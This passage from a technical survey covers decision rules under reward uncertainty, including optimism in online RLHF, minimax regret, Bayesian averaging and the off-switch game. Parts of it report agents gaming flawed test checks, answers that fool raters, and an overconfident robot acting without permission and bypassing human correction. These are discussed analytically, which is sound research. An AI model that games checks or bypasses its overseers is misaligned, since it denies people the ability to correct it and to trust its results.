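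Without deliberate optimism, the regret bound includes a factor of exp(1/beta). At a beta of 1, this factor is 2.7. Wu and colleagues ran simulations at that setting with six possible actions and found that optimism reduced regret only slightly. At a beta of 0.1, as in the example of the rare excellent answer, the factor is about 22,000. Deliberate optimism is therefore most useful when the penalty is weak and the best answers are rare, a case their simulations do not test.

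### Comparisons with a foregone result

A comparison gives little information about the size of the reward gap when one answer nearly always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose reward is 5 higher than its opponent's wins 99.3% of the time, and one whose reward is 6 higher wins 99.8%. Estimating the gap from a win rate *p* over *n* comparisons gives a typical error of 1/√(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*)). Estimating a gap near 0 to within 0.5 therefore takes 16 comparisons, but a gap of 5 takes about 600 and a gap of 6 about 1,600. Each further point of gap multiplies the number of comparisons needed by roughly *e*, or 2.7.

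Some online RLHF methods always take the second answer in each comparison from the reference policy. Once the current policy is much better than the reference policy, it wins nearly every comparison, and the results no longer show which of its answers are best. In *Avoiding $\exp(R_{max})$ scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify this as the reason earlier guarantees for online RLHF grow exponentially with *R*max, the width of the reward range.

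A stronger opponent solves the problem. If two answers beat a weak one by 5 and 6 points, comparing them with each other gives a win rate of 73%, which is easy to tell from 50%. The method of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, works as follows:

1. It starts with the reference policy as the opponent.
2. It trains a new policy on comparisons with the opponent's answers. The bonus favours reward functions under which the new policy would often beat the opponent, instead of those that promise a high reward.
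3. It makes the new policy the opponent and repeats the process about *R*max times.

Even against a weak opponent, each repetition improves the policy by at least a constant amount. The opponent eventually comes close enough to the best policy for win rates to reveal differences in reward. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed then grows with the seventh power of *R*max rather than exponentially. This is an advance for very wide reward ranges, but the seventh power is smaller than exp(*R*max) only when *R*max is above about 21. Earlier bounds often have larger exponents, which would lower that threshold.

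The practical lesson, to keep the opponent strong, does not depend on the bound. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that taking both answers from the current policy led to an average score of 0.21 after three rounds, compared with −2.63 when one answer came from the previous round's policy and one from the reference policy. The win rates against the starting model hardly differed (92.5% and 91.7%) because both policies already beat it nearly every time. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds a bonus to the estimated reward and also keeps the opponent strong, by taking one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy.

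### Results from 2026

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier bonuses depend too much on the current policy. If a few early comparisons make an answer look bad, the policy soon stops giving it, and the error can last for many rounds. Their method, DEPO, calculates the bonus from the record of past comparisons. It describes each pair of answers by the difference *d* between their features, taken from the language model's internal state, and adds

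width × √(*d*ᵀ *V*⁻¹ *d*),

where *V* is a matrix that accumulates the differences in all past pairs. If *n* past pairs differ in the same way as the new one, the bonus shrinks roughly with 1/√*n*, as in the bandit. If past pairs differed in length but never in accuracy, it is large for a pair that differs in accuracy. DEPO therefore looks for the comparisons whose absence leaves part of the reward undetermined.

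Zhang and colleagues compared four methods after three rounds of training. XPO is another method with an exploration bonus, and POPO is the training step inside SE-POPO. The first two columns show results for a model based on Llama-3-8B, and the third shows results for a coding model based on Qwen2.5.

| Method | Win rate judged by the training rater | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, different judge | Easy coding problems solved |
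|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (no bonus) | 72.5% | 36.1% | 57.6% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2% | 58.4% |
| POPO | 73.2% | 40.1% | 58.2% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6% | 62.5% |

All three bonuses help, though the gains on the first measure are small. Too much optimism can hurt performance. Doubling DEPO's default bonus weight lowered its win rate on general prompts from 92.8% to 89.6%, below the 90.2% it achieved with a tenth of the default weight.

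*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports the largest saving in human effort, using a related method that isn't strictly optimistic. The method generates 16 answers to each prompt and scores them with 100 versions of the reward model's final layers. It then requests feedback on the pair for which the versions' predicted choices vary most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, this means comparing "positive" with "neutral" rather than two ways of writing "positive". With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model matched the performance that ordinary offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

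A UCB rule would prefer answers that might be excellent, whereas this method may select two poor answers when it is uncertain which one people would choose. The policy learns from the ordinary reward estimate, so uncertainty affects only which answers raters compare. Part of the tenfold saving comes from updating the model continuously, and another reward model simulated the raters. The paper's figure of a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

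Other researchers reward novelty more directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists methods that give bonuses for rare outcomes, differences in meaning, and answers whose features a second network predicts badly. The last of these adds prediction error to the reward, while the caution method for best-of-N subtracts it.

### When trying an option teaches nothing

The case for optimism holds only if the system can recover from its errors and has enough rounds left to benefit from what it learns. Online RLHF usually meets the first condition while a model is only writing text, because a bad trial answer goes to a rater rather than a user and uses up only one comparison. But an agent that explores by deleting files on a live system may do damage that can't be undone.

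Developers can limit this risk by exploring with an optimistic policy and deploying a pessimistic one. *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic* (Nauman and Cygan, 2025) trains both for simulated robots. The optimistic policy chooses the actions that generate new data, and the pessimistic policy learns from those data and acts when performance matters. Across 30 movement and manipulation tasks, the combination learned from fewer trials than the comparison methods and performed better at the end.

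The assumption that feedback is truthful is harder to satisfy. In the build-cache example, scores based on summaries that omit the deleted files mislead optimists and pessimists alike. With the same margin as before, the upper bound for the bold action B falls from 43 after one run to 13.3 after a hundred. It approaches 10 rather than the true value of −3 under R2, so a UCB agent continues to prefer B to the status quo and loses 5 on every run. None of its many runs produces data that could show the mistake.

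Such a blind spot can do more harm under optimism than under passive sampling. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is excellent and three in 10,000 look excellent to the raters but are bad. Passive sampling rarely finds either kind. An optimistic search looks for both, the raters approve both, and three quarters of the rare answers that training then reinforces are bad. More feedback from the same raters makes the system more confident in the bad answers as well as the good ones.

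Most of these experiments could not detect this problem, because the same model acts as rater during training and as judge in the main tests. Chen and colleagues defend this setup by arguing that, in practice, the same people would provide both kinds of judgement. The setup fairly tests whether a method satisfies its raters efficiently, but it counts an answer that fools them as a success. SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's, which hints at the problem, and Chen and colleagues explain that the bonus encourages length. The AlpacaEval results, which come from a different judge and adjust for length, suggest that padding does not explain the whole gain.

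The evidence is stronger when the results are checked without relying on anyone's impression. Zhang and colleagues checked DEPO's coding results by running the programs on test cases, and Li and colleagues checked the maths results with a program that verifies answers. Some of the largest gains from exploration appear in these experiments. But these checks also have flaws, which some agents have exploited to pass tests by cheating, and an optimistic system will find those flaws faster too.

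Asghari and colleagues expect that comparing answers will become too difficult for people as the answers grow more complex. They propose that an AI system should help, for example by giving a reason why one answer is better, which a person then checks. In the cache example, this would restore the self-correction only if the reason mentioned the deleted files. If the assistant wrote the reason from the same summary, the rater still could not distinguish R1 from R2.

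## The case for minimising the largest regret

When raters cannot distinguish R1 from R2, someone has to choose an action while either candidate could be true. Minimax regret suits this situation because it limits how much reward a wrong choice can lose, whichever candidate is true. The most detailed work on the rule comes from economists who study treatment choice, in which a planner decides whether to replace an existing policy or medical treatment with a new one.

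### A status quo and an innovation

Let the status quo be worth 0 to each person, and let *v* be the average benefit of the innovation. The planner knows only that *v* lies between *L* and *U*. The planner should adopt the innovation if both bounds are positive and keep the status quo if both are negative. The choice is hard when *L* is negative and *U* is positive.

Such a range comes from combining data with assumptions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the example of three clinicians whose records put a patient's probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest of the original ranges, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect this result. The result is only as credible as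 the assumption that the groups have the same probability of survival.

Manski objects to the common practice of picking one hypothesis, often the simplest, from those that fit the data equally well and acting as if it were true. Nobody has shown that this leads to good decisions. The same objection applies to a team that plans with whichever reward model its optimiser returned. As an alternative, Manski describes earlier work on climate policy. Researchers cannot tell from past data which of several dozen climate models is best, so they treated each credible model as possibly correct and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, instead of merging the models into one forecast. A team with several reward models that fit equally well could do the same.

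### Why maximin keeps the status quo

Maximin is of little use to the planner because, as an earlier section explained, it keeps a status quo of known value whatever the data show. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove this more generally, for a status quo whose value may also be uncertain. Their theorem assumes that the innovation is no better than the status quo in at least one state of the world, and that the status quo's lowest value across all such states equals its lowest value across all states.

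The proof is short. In any state, a decision rule has an expected payoff of

(value of the status quo) + *v* × (probability that the rule adopts the innovation).

1. In states where *v* is zero or negative, the second term cannot be positive, so no rule does better than the status quo.
2. The worst case of any rule is therefore no higher than the status quo's lowest value over those states.
3. By the second condition, this is also the status quo's lowest value over all states, which is the worst case of a rule that never adopts. No rule has a better worst case.

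The theorem does not apply if the status quo, S, is at its worst exactly when the innovation, B, would help. Suppose a cache may be so full that all work stops unless someone frees space. In that state S is worth −5 and B is worth 10, and otherwise S is worth 2 and B is worth −3. The worst cases are −5 for S and −3 for B, so a planner who must choose one of them by maximin picks B. If both options could be arbitrarily bad, every rule typically has the same worst case, so maximin gives no guidance.

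The theorem does not apply to a lower confidence bound, because the bound ignores states in which the observed data would be very unlikely. Suppose the planner has an unbiased estimate of *v* with a standard deviation of 1. A pessimist adopts the innovation if the estimate minus 1.645 is positive, which keeps the chance of adopting a harmful innovation below 5%. Compared with never adopting, this rule has an expected loss of at most 0.008, which occurs when *v* is about −0.4. If *v* is 3, the expected gain is 2.7. A planner using maximin would still reject the rule because of the possible loss of 0.008.

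The pessimist's rule still does badly on regret. If *v* is 1.45, it fails to adopt the innovation 58% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.84. A planner who adopts whenever the estimate is positive never has an expected regret above 0.17. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) cites proofs that this threshold is the minimax-regret rule when noise is the only error in the estimate.

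Manski makes a similar criticism of medical practice, where doctors often keep the old treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that the old and new treatments are equally good. The pessimist's rule is a test of this kind, which limits the probability of one mistake regardless of how much harm either mistake would do. Regret in any state is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the resulting loss, so it treats wrongly adopting an option the same way as wrongly refusing it, though a planner may have reasons to weight them differently.

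### Dividing people between the options

A planner who can give the innovation to some people and not to others can reduce the largest regret further. Suppose a fraction *z* of people receive it.

1. If *v* is positive, everyone should have received it. The planner loses (1 − *z*) × *v* per person, which is at most (1 − *z*)*U*.
2. If *v* is negative, nobody should have received it. The planner loses −*z* × *v*, which is at most −*zL*.
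3. A higher *z* lowers the first limit and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal.

Setting (1 − *z*)*U* equal to −*zL* gives Manski's rule:

*z* = *U* / (*U* − *L*).

In the earlier example of trials abroad, the effect of a programme at home lies between −2 and 4. Under the rule, the planner gives the programme to two thirds of the population and loses at most 1.33 per person. The planner could lose 2 by giving it to everyone, or 4 by giving it to no one. Manski compares dividing the population to not "putting all eggs in one basket". Treating everyone alike rules out one kind of error but leaves the planner fully exposed to the other, while a division guarantees some error but limits its size.

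When the value of both options is uncertain, the same formula applies to the difference between them. For the answers *b* and *c*, which nobody has compared, *r*(*c*) − *r*(*b*) lies between −1 and 0.595, so the rule gives *c* a share of

0.595 / (0.595 + 1) ≈ 0.37.

The largest regret is then also about 0.37, compared with 0.595 for always giving *b* and 1 for always giving *c*. Answer *a* gets no share because it is worse than *b* under every feasible reward.

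Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the general result for two options. If relying on one option could lose *M*₁ and relying on the other could lose *M*₂, the best division could lose

*M*₁*M*₂ / (*M*₁ + *M*₂).

In the best case, when *M*₁ and *M*₂ are equal, this is half of what the better single option could lose. The advantage is small when one option is much safer than the other.

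Someone who maximises expected value never needs to divide people between options, because the expected value of a mixture lies between those of its parts. Maximin still gives *b* to everyone. It favours a mixture only if the options do badly in different states. For example, if one option is worth 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second, an even division guarantees 0.5.

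The 2023 paper *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* explains that the criterion is appealing because a rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best possible in every state. A maximum regret of 0.37 is too large to guarantee this for *b* and *c*.

### When the estimate is also noisy

In practice, a planner has to estimate the range. Suppose a trial gives an estimate *Y* of the innovation's effect on its participants, with noise of standard deviation *s*. The effect on the population the planner cares about may differ from the effect on the participants by up to *k*. More participants would reduce *s* but not *k*.

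In this setting, the minimax-regret rule depends on the ratio of *k* to *s*. If *k* is at most √(π/2) × *s*, or about 1.25*s*, the planner should adopt the innovation for everyone when *Y* is positive and for no one when it is negative. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when *k* is larger, no sharp threshold is optimal.

To see where 1.25 comes from, suppose first that the true effect in the trial is 0. The effect on the target population could then be *k* or −*k*, and the data look the same in both cases. A rule that adopts with probability *p* has an expected regret of *k*(1 − *p*) if the effect is *k* and *kp* if it is −*k*, so no rule can guarantee an expected regret below *k*/2.

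Now suppose that the trial effect is slightly negative, at −*e*, while the effect on the target population is *k* − *e*. A planner with a sharp threshold at 0 wrongly keeps the status quo with probability Φ(*e*/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The expected regret is

(*k* − *e*) × Φ(*e*/*s*).

At *e* = 0 the regret is *k*/2. For a small positive *e*, the lower stake reduces regret by about *e*/2, but the higher chance of error adds about 0.4*ke*/*s*. When *k* exceeds 1.25*s*, the increase is larger than the reduction, so the threshold rule's regret is more than *k*/2.

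The remedy is to raise the adopted share gradually. Montiel Olea and colleagues derive a rule whose share rises in a straight line from 0 at *Y* = −ρ to 1 at *Y* = ρ, where ρ is the positive solution of

ρ = *k* × (2Φ(ρ/*s*) − 1).

This value makes the two effects of a small *e* cancel. With *k* = 2 and *s* = 1, ρ is about 1.88. As the noise shrinks, ρ approaches *k*, and the rule becomes Manski's rule applied to the range from *Y* − *k* to *Y* + *k*.

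Yata found a different optimal rule. It adds random noise to the estimate until the total standard deviation reaches *k*/1.25 and then adopts if the result is positive. With *k* = 2 and *s* = 1, the three rules compare as follows.

| Estimate *Y* | Sharp threshold | Straight-line share | Probability of adopting with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 23% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 63% | 66% |
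| 1 | 100% | 77% | 79% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Largest expected regret | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sharp threshold is only 5% worse than the optimum here, and many planners would accept that for a simpler rule. But the difference grows as the trial becomes more precise. If *s* falls to 0.1, the threshold's largest expected regret rises to about 1.76 while the optimum stays at 1.00. The case for dividing people is therefore stronger when the data are precise and the remaining uncertainty is ambiguity. Yata explains that with little noise, a sharp threshold makes the planner's choice too predictable, so in some states the planner chooses wrongly almost every time and loses a lot. A noisier estimate already makes the choice partly random.

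The calculation can also show how much ambiguity there can be before the decision changes. With *s* = 1 and an estimate of 1, the straight-line rule supports adoption for everyone as long as *k* is at most about 1.46. A planner who required the whole estimated range to be positive would adopt for everyone only up to *k* = 1.

Minimax regret can favour the status quo. Yata applied the rule to a programme in Burkina Faso that had built schools in 132 villages, chosen by a score, to decide whether to build more in the top 20% of the ineligible villages. The analysis measured benefits by enrolment and assumed a limit on how much average enrolment could change with each point of the score. Across the plausible range of limits, the rule implied that expansion would not be worth its cost.

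### Many optimal rules

Any weighted average of the straight-line and added-noise rules is also optimal, so a planner who wants only to minimise the largest regret has infinitely many rules to choose from. These rules can recommend different actions on the same data. For an estimate of 2 in the table, one rule gives the innovation to everyone and another withholds it 5% of the time.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that under partial identification, no decision rule in their setting can be eliminated on the grounds that another is never worse and sometimes better. Manski similarly accepts that when no option is at least as good as the others in every state, a planner can defend a choice as reasonable but cannot call it optimal.

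Montiel Olea and colleagues propose choosing the minimax-regret rule that randomises over the narrowest range of estimates. Among rules of a natural type, in which the adopted share rises smoothly and symmetrically with the evidence, only the straight-line rule meets this criterion. In their worked example, it also has a lower largest regret than Yata's rule for almost every fixed value of the trial effect. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but the preference for a narrower range of randomisation is not part of minimax regret.

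A planner who is not allowed to randomise could imitate a lottery by making the decision depend on irrelevant details of the data. For example, the planner might adopt the innovation at an estimate of 1.01 and reject it at 1.02. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider such rules unattractive and see little value in pursuing them.

### What a fraction means in practice

Yata notes that a share of 0.37 can mean either that 37% of people get the innovation or that there is a 37% chance that everyone does. Both have the same expected regret, but the second can lead to a larger average loss. If developers give *c* to 37% of the users who ask a question, the average loss per user cannot exceed about 0.37. If a single draw decides for all users, there is a 37% chance that everyone gets *c*, which could be worse than *b* by 1.

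Large losses from an unlucky draw also matter when the randomness comes from the data. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, describe a trial with 100 successes, each worth 1, and 99 failures, each worth −1, against a status quo worth 0. A planner who follows the average would treat everyone, but would treat no one if one success had been a failure. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu propose minimising the largest average squared regret, which penalises large losses more heavily. Their rule treats 54% of people in the first case and 46% in the second.

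This protection can raise the average regret. In another of their examples, the innovation is worth 1 and the planner sees one estimate with a standard deviation of 1. Following the sign of the estimate leads to the largest possible regret 16% of the time. The squared-regret rule has only a 1.4% chance of a regret above 0.95, but its average regret is 0.21 instead of 0.16. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) extends the rule to ambiguous effects. The share is always between 0 and 1, and it moves towards one half as the ambiguity grows.

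Manski's formula gives *c* a share of 0.37 whether or not anyone will observe the results. This share is therefore different from the first stage of a software release, in which developers often give a change to a small share of users before everyone else. The early assignments in a staged process are there to produce information. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) describes an experimenter who assigns treatments one person at a time, observes each outcome, and eventually stops and gives a single treatment to everyone who remains.

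If raters can compare *b* and *c*, a much smaller trial may show which is better, and the developers can then give that answer to everyone. If raters see only misleading summaries, the developers learn nothing from the first stage, however many users it includes. The fraction is then a permanent hedge, and calling it a staged deployment would wrongly suggest that the problem will resolve itself.

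Dividing the caches between two actions can also reduce the largest average regret. Suppose a company has 700 similar caches, compresses the large files in 500 of them and deletes those files in the other 200. This is a mixture of 5/7 H and 2/7 B. The average regret is 5/7 × 4 under R1 and 5/7 × 2 + 2/7 × 5 under R2. Both equal about 2.86, while using H everywhere has a largest regret of 4. But if R2 is true, the teams that share the other 200 caches lose their large files, and the company's lower average regret may not matter to them.

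*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that laws or norms of equal treatment often rule out such divisions. With two options, the planner must then choose the one that would have received the larger share. For *b* and *c*, that means giving everyone *b*, which raises the largest regret from 0.37 to 0.595. The formula also assumes that the payoff from treating one person does not depend on how many others receive the same treatment. That assumption would fail if the company could recover lost files for a few teams but not for 200 caches at once. An agent with only one cache and one chance to act can randomise its choice but cannot diversify.

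### Training an agent against its largest regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the criterion to choose the situations in which an agent trains. The aim is to reduce goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner earns almost as much reward in training as going to the cheese, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese when it is elsewhere.

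The paper calls a maze "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal (the corner) can fall more than *C* short of the best return for the true goal (the cheese), where returns lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and β their share after deployment. Training may stop once the average return is within ε of the best achievable.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of mazes. If α is at most ε, some policy is good enough to end training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and falls more than β*C* short of the best return there. If 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, heading for the corner lowers the average training return by at most 0.01. If all mazes are distinguishing after deployment, the same policy may get almost no return. The theorem shows that such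 a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

Under the second theorem, if a policy's largest regret over all mazes is within ε of the smallest achievable, its return is within ε of the best possible for any mix of mazes after deployment. The agent can see which maze it is in, so it can act optimally in each one, which makes the smallest achievable maximum regret 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore in every mix. By contrast, a system that cannot tell whether R1 or R2 is true has no option with zero regret under both.

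Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated grid worlds:

- **Cheese in the Corner** is the maze described above.
- **Cheese on a Dish** rewards reaching the cheese, which usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- **Keys and Chests** rewards opening chests with keys. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting too many.

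They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested the agents only on distinguishing mazes. The ordinary method drew mazes from each fixed mix. Two regret-based methods kept a store of mazes with high estimated regret and trained the agent on those. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also made random edits to stored mazes.

When 1% of the training mazes were distinguishing mazes, ordinary training failed in Cheese in the Corner, but every regret-based method taught the mouse to find the cheese. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing mazes to succeed in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, while 1% was enough in Cheese on a Dish. The regret-based methods worked by showing the agent distinguishing mazes much more often than the original mix did.

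Every method still depended on its regret estimate and its source of mazes. In the practical version, the regret in a maze was the best score the agent had ever achieved there minus its current average. This is a poor estimate in Keys and Chests, because an agent rarely gets a high score by chance when there are few chests. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. When an algorithm supplied the true best score instead, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested. Developers of realistic agents will seldom have such an algorithm. The methods also struggled when distinguishing mazes were extremely rare, and when there were none, they could find one only if the edits could create it.

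The paper also shows that training for the highest minimum return can still produce the wrong goal if no policy can earn much in some mazes. An adversary that looks for low returns might choose a maze where walls surround the cheese. Every policy earns 0 in that maze, so the mouse learns nothing from it. The regret is also 0, so an adversary that looks for high regret chooses mazes where better behaviour is possible.

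The method assumes that the reward signal is reliable in the rare mazes that matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain there. If the cache task is scored from summaries that never mention deleted files, the agent gets a high score for deleting other teams' files even when the adversary finds a cache full of them. The estimated regret is then low, so training does not focus on that case. The method can therefore correct for the rarity of a situation, but not for a wrong reward in it.

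### Options that nobody chooses

Unlike maximin and expected value, minimax regret can rank two options differently depending on a third option that it does not choose. Suppose the agent gains an option D, which deletes every file in the cache and is worth 14 under R1 and −10 under R2. The best available reward under R1 rises from 10 to 14, which raises every other option's regret under R1 by 4.

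| Option | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Largest regret | Largest regret without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (status quo) | 12 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| B (bold action) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| H (hedge) | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| D (delete everything) | 0 | 12 | 12 | – |

If the agent must choose one option, the rule now picks B instead of H, although the payoffs of B and H have not changed. Maximin still picks S, and expected value at even odds still picks B. The problem remains if the agent can mix options. Adding D raises B's share of the best mixture from 2/7 to 6/7, even though D itself gets no share. The new mixture gives the other 1/7 to H and has a largest regret of 4.57.

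A defender can reply that D is relevant because it shows that more is at stake if R1 is true. With D available, an agent that chooses H could forgo a gain of 8 instead of 4. This reply is reasonable if the developers would allow D, but poor if they would never let an agent delete everything, because an option the agent does not have would lead it to compress fewer files and delete more.

The split also depends on the assumed limits on the reward. If rewards can range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, *r*(*c*) − *r*(*b*) lies between −10 and 9.595, and Manski's rule raises the share of *c* from 0.37 to 0.49. Wider limits move the split closer to even, whatever people have said about *a* and *b*, while maximin still chooses *b*.

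A language model makes both problems harder, because nobody can list all its possible answers. A team would have to compute regret from a sample, and a larger sample could add an answer that is excellent under one candidate reward and terrible under another. Adding that answer might reverse the choice between two others, even if it isn't chosen itself. Developers who use the rule should therefore remove forbidden options before computing regret, and check whether the choice stays the same after small changes to the list of options and to the limits on the reward.

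## The case for averaging over reward functions

A Bayesian decision maker assigns a probability to each candidate reward and picks the option with the highest expected value. In the cache example, they would pick the status quo S if *p*, the probability of R1, is below 1/3, the hedge H if *p* is between 1/3 and 3/7, and the bold action B if *p* is above 3/7.

Averaging accounts for the stakes through the payoffs. Suppose the other teams would need months to recreate their files, so that B is worth −100 under R2 instead of −3. B then averages 110*p* − 100 and beats H, which averages 6*p*, only if *p* is above about 0.96. The same rule now requires a much higher *p* before the agent chooses B, so adding a separate penalty for high stakes would count them twice.

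### Caution without risk aversion

Defenders of averaging over reward functions argue that an agent that does this should in principle need no explicit risk aversion, because the benefits people want from risk aversion arise in other ways.

One of those benefits is protection from the optimizer's curse. In the earlier two-armed bandit, where the better arm 1 has 100 recorded pulls and arm 2 has one, choosing the arm with the higher sample mean picks the wrong arm 16% of the time. A Bayesian who starts out expecting each mean to be about 0, with a standard deviation of 1, multiplies arm 1's sample mean by 100/101 and arm 2's by 1/2. This lowers the error rate to 2.6% without adding a penalty for uncertainty. But a Bayesian who starts out expecting means of about 1 still errs 16% of the time, because a single pull does little to correct the false expectation about arm 2.

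An averaging agent also has a reason to ask before it acts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for a language-model agent that can question its user. Let *V*(*b*) be the average reward of the best option under the agent's beliefs *b*, and let *b*ᵧ be its beliefs after hearing the answer *y*. The question is worth

(average of *V*(*b*ᵧ) over the possible answers) − *V*(*b*),

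and the agent asks if this is more than the cost of interrupting the user.

Suppose the cache agent can ask whether anyone minds losing files that other teams are using. At even odds, it would choose B without asking, for an average of 3.5. After an honest answer, it would choose B under R1 and S under R2, for an average of 6, so the question is worth 2.5. If *p* is 0.9, the question is worth only 0.5. But if the penalty for deleting needed files is 100, the question is worth 3.8 at the same *p*. An agent that asked only when its confidence fell below a fixed threshold would treat the last two cases alike.

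Dong and colleagues tested this on tasks that included guessing an animal, where a right answer was worth 1, and diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. With two language models from 2025, the calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to household tasks with simulated users. Its assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often calculated that asking first would gain nothing.

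Reversible actions are valuable for a related reason. Suppose the cache agent can move the large files to an archive, with a penalty 1 point larger than for deleting them. Archiving is worth 9 under R1. Under R2, the other teams complain and the agent restores their files, for a total of 0. If R1 and R2 are equally likely, archiving averages 4.5, which is higher than the average for deletion. If nobody could complain, the files would stay in the archive and archiving would be worth −4 under R2. Its average would then be 2.5, which is lower than the average for deletion. The agent prefers the reversible action only because it expects to learn something later.

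Future tasks can be another reason to keep options open. The method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives an agent extra reward for remaining able to carry out tasks it might receive later, and it treats every possible goal as equally likely. Returning to the starting state is one of these goals, so an irreversible action reduces the extra reward.

### Deferring to a person

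*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the value of information to human oversight. A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. In the cache example, if switching off leaves the status quo, B gains 8 under R1 and loses 5 under R2. At even odds, acting directly gains 1.5 on average. Proposing B to someone who judges it correctly gains 4 on average, because that person blocks it under R2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person never lowers the average, and raises it whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly.

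This incentive weakens as the robot becomes more confident or the person less reliable. Suppose the person approves B 83% of the time under R1 and 27% under R2, the rates given by the paper's model of noisy judgement with the noise parameter set to 5. If *p* is 0.9, acting directly gains 6.7 on average and deferring gains 5.9, so a robot that maximises the average acts without permission. That is the right choice if 0.9 is the right probability, but an overconfident robot bypasses the person who could have corrected it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

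If the agent cannot learn anything more before the outcome is settled, this kind of caution disappears. Averaging over reward functions then gives the same behaviour as planning with the mean of the candidate reward functions. The agent will still avoid an option with a bad average, but it is indifferent between an option worth exactly 3 and one with an even chance of being worth −94 or 100.

### A written reward as evidence

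When no more information is coming, the mean depends heavily on the prior, as research on inverse reward design illustrates. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that an engineer writes as evidence about the true reward. They assume that the engineer had a particular training environment in mind and tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour there. The probability that the engineer writes a given proxy reward is proportional to

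exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training),

where β measures the engineer's skill. (It is unrelated to the beta in the KL penalty.) Bayes' rule combines this with a prior to give a probability for each possible true reward.

The experiments in "Inverse Reward Design" use a grid world called Lavaland. The engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass, but forgets that lava exists when writing the proxy reward. The training map has no lava, so the engineer is equally likely to write this proxy whether the true reward penalises lava or ignores it. The proxy therefore doesn't change the robot's prior beliefs about lava.

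Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when they had no direct indicator of terrain and had to rely on 50 raw sensor features. But the method also had robots plan for the worst reward in a sample from their beliefs because, according to the paper's appendix, planning with the average would have ignored the uncertainty that the method had worked out. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines separate proxies for separate environments, plans with the average instead.

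*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the difference on a single tile. The robot's prior for the tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After the robot learns from demonstrations, planning with the mean gives crossing the tile a value of 8.0 and going around it a value of 5.2, so the robot crosses. Planning with the mean minus two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, and the robot goes around.

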